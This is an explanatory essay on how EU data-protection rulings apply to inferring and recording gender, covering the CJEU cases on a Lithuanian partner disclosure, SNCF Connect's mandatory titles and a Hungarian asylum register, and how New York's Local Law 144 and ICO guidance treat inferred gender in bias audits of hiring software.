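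The Court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the directive it replaced did not allow Lithuania to publish the partner's name in this way. A general reference to "a partner" and that person's interests would have served the fight against corruption.

The Court also held that publishing information that could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation counts as processing "special category" data, the sensitive data that the GDPR protects more strictly. *What is in a name?*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that a couple's first names suggest each partner's gender, and the two genders together suggest the couple's sexual orientation.

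Each step in such a chain adds errors. Suppose that 2% of the couples in a database are same-sex, and that a name lookup makes independent mistakes about each partner. A different-sex couple will look like a same-sex couple whenever the lookup gets exactly one partner wrong. With these invented figures, most of the "same-sex" labels can be false even when the lookup is fairly accurate:

| Error rate per person | Different-sex couples labelled same-sex | Same-sex couples labelled same-sex | "Same-sex" labels that are correct |
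|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 16% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 96.1% | 33% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 50% |

In a country that persecutes gay people, such a list would endanger the couples it identified correctly and many others as well.

Gender is not on the GDPR's list of special categories, so the ruling doesn't make every guess about it sensitive data. The ICO treats traits that providers infer from names as special category data, which is clearly right for ethnicity but less clear for gender alone. The ruling matters most when a database links partners. Read broadly, it could cover any list of couples' names, such as the holders of joint bank accounts, even if nobody uses the names to infer sexual orientation. But the case was about publication online, and a court might treat a private list differently.

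### Titles on train tickets

Case C-394/23 concerned SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online and required buyers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" as their title. Mousse, an LGBTI rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse then took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

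The company wanted titles to personalise its messages. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) that this personalisation was not "objectively indispensable" for selling a ticket, because the company could greet everyone in the same neutral way. The company could also claim a legitimate interest, another legal ground for using personal data, but this would fail if it had not told customers what the interest was when it collected the data, if it used more data than strictly necessary, or if the customers' rights outweighed the interest, for instance because of a risk of discrimination.

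The Conseil d’État applied the ruling on 31 July 2025, according to ILGA-Europe's *French Court orders end to mandatory gender titles on train tickets*. SNCF Connect may still ask for a title, as the Conseil d’État's *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory* indicates. The court also held that offering some services by gender doesn't justify requiring a title from every passenger.

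The ruling doesn't decide whether the company could instead infer titles by looking up first names, as the German customer database that fills in "Cher Monsieur" does, because it concerns titles that customers supplied. But most of the reasoning would still apply. A neutral greeting would work just as well, and customers would be less likely to know what the company was doing. It would also be odd if a company could avoid a limit on asking for gender by guessing it. The ruling offers much less guidance on inference for research or bias checks, where a neutral greeting can't replace the data.

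### The right to correct a label

Case C-247/23 was about a wrong gender entry in Hungary's asylum register. An Iranian national received refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of his transgender identity. His medical certificates stated that his gender identity was male, but the register listed him as female. In 2022 he asked the authority to correct the entry, and it refused because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery.

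The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) explains that the accuracy of data depends on why an authority collected them. If the purpose was to identify the person, the gender entry would appear to refer to the gender that person lived in, not the one assigned at birth. The authority could ask for reasonable evidence, but never for proof of surgery. Hungary also couldn't refuse to correct the entry on the ground that its law had no procedure for recognising a change of gender.

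The same right should help someone whose gender a company has guessed wrongly. If a shop stores "female" for an Italian man called Andrea and uses it to address him, the entry is inaccurate for that purpose. His own statement ought to be enough evidence, since the entry affects little except how the shop addresses him.

Other labels are harder to challenge. If the field is meant to record perceived gender, "female" may be accurate for Andrea in Germany. A company could also store "70% likely to be female", which describes people with that name and remains true whatever this customer's gender. The ruling doesn't settle whether he could have such an entry corrected.

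Whether a register entry counts as inaccurate can depend on how the field is defined. *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register* (Szabó, 2026) describes a woman who asked the Hungarian authorities to change "male" to "female" in the national register of personal data and addresses. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, refused, reasoning that this register copies its entry from the birth register, which records sex at birth, so the entry was not inaccurate merely because she lives as a woman.

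Szabó, who advised the claimant's lawyer, argues that the decision violates EU law because the address register exists to identify people in the present, and the birth register could keep the original entry. He has the better argument if identification is the purpose, since the Court of Justice made purpose the test. But a company could copy the Kúria's approach by defining its field as "usual gender of first name" and then using it as if it meant the customer's gender. To prevent this, a court would have to look at how the company uses the field as well as what it calls it.

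The right to correction is also of little use to people who don't know they have been labeled, such as the job candidates in the ICO's audits. Correcting a label requires telling the company one's gender, which some people had deliberately withheld. For them, deletion or a right to refuse would be a better remedy.

### Checking for discrimination without a gender field

Privacy law favours holding less data about gender, but a company can't compare how it treats men and women without knowing people's gender. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using software that substantially helps them choose among applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares the software's selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

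New York City doesn't allow auditors to guess these traits. The enforcing agency's guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states, "Imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit." An employer without enough data of its own can use test data or records from other employers that use the same software. According to *NYC’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, this ban differs from other areas of law.

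Such audits usually measure the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. Many of the British providers treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose a tool selects 13% of men and 10% of women, a ratio of 0.77. If half the applicants were women and the auditor inferred gender with the error rates that Gender API had on the marathon runners, the measured ratio would be 0.80, and the tool would narrowly pass.

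The city's only requirement for test data is that the published summary explain where the data came from. An auditor could apparently send the software invented résumés with men's and women's names, as researchers do in correspondence experiments, so nobody would have to guess a real applicant's gender. But this would measure only how the software responds to names, so it could miss a tool that ignores names but marks women down for career breaks.

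The law has other gaps. It requires employers to publish audit results but not to act on bad ones, though other discrimination laws may. An auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would often exclude non-binary applicants even if the employer recorded their gender. The law also doesn't cover software that finds people who haven't applied for a job, so the British tool that let recruiters filter potential candidates by inferred gender would not have needed an audit in New York for that use.

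The auditors of Upstart, the US lending platform, used the method that New York forbids because lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't record applicants' sex, whereas employers in New York can ask for it. Under New York's rule, auditors of these lenders would have little real data unless the lenders changed what they collect. The Upstart audit is evidence of what one firm did and doesn't establish what federal lending regulators would accept in 2026.

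Some of the British providers removed demographic information, and anything that might stand in for it, from what their software could read, instead of asking for people's gender or guessing it. This protects privacy and prevents the software from reacting to a name. But a provider that holds no gender data can't check whether it has removed every clue to gender. In the experiment on salary estimates from language models, describing a candidate in masculine or feminine terms changed the estimate, separately from any effect of the name.

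The ICO recommends collecting demographic details through an optional survey after the recruitment process. One provider of game-based tests already did this and attached the answers to anonymous profiles. It kept the profiles of candidates who didn't answer as a separate set, and used them to check whether the tool behaved similarly for candidates of unknown gender. This respects candidates' refusal to answer better than inferring their gender from their name does, although a difference between the two sets would not show which gender was worse off.

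Many employers already ask new staff for their gender to monitor equality. The ICO accepts that these answers are more accurate than inferred labels, but warns that reusing them to test software, instead of running a new survey, is unlikely to comply with the rule that data collected for one purpose should not be used for an incompatible one. The records also cover only people who were hired, so on their own they can't show the rate at which the software rejected women.

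A survey alone may get too few answers for a precise comparison. The study of Stockholm incomes inferred gender for everyone, then corrected the result with a random sample of known cases. New York's rule and the ICO's statement that inferred data will not be accurate enough for bias monitoring both exclude this method. Both are stricter than accuracy requires for a single published ratio. But a ban on inferred data also removes the reason to attach a guessed gender to each applicant's record, where a recruiter could later filter by it.
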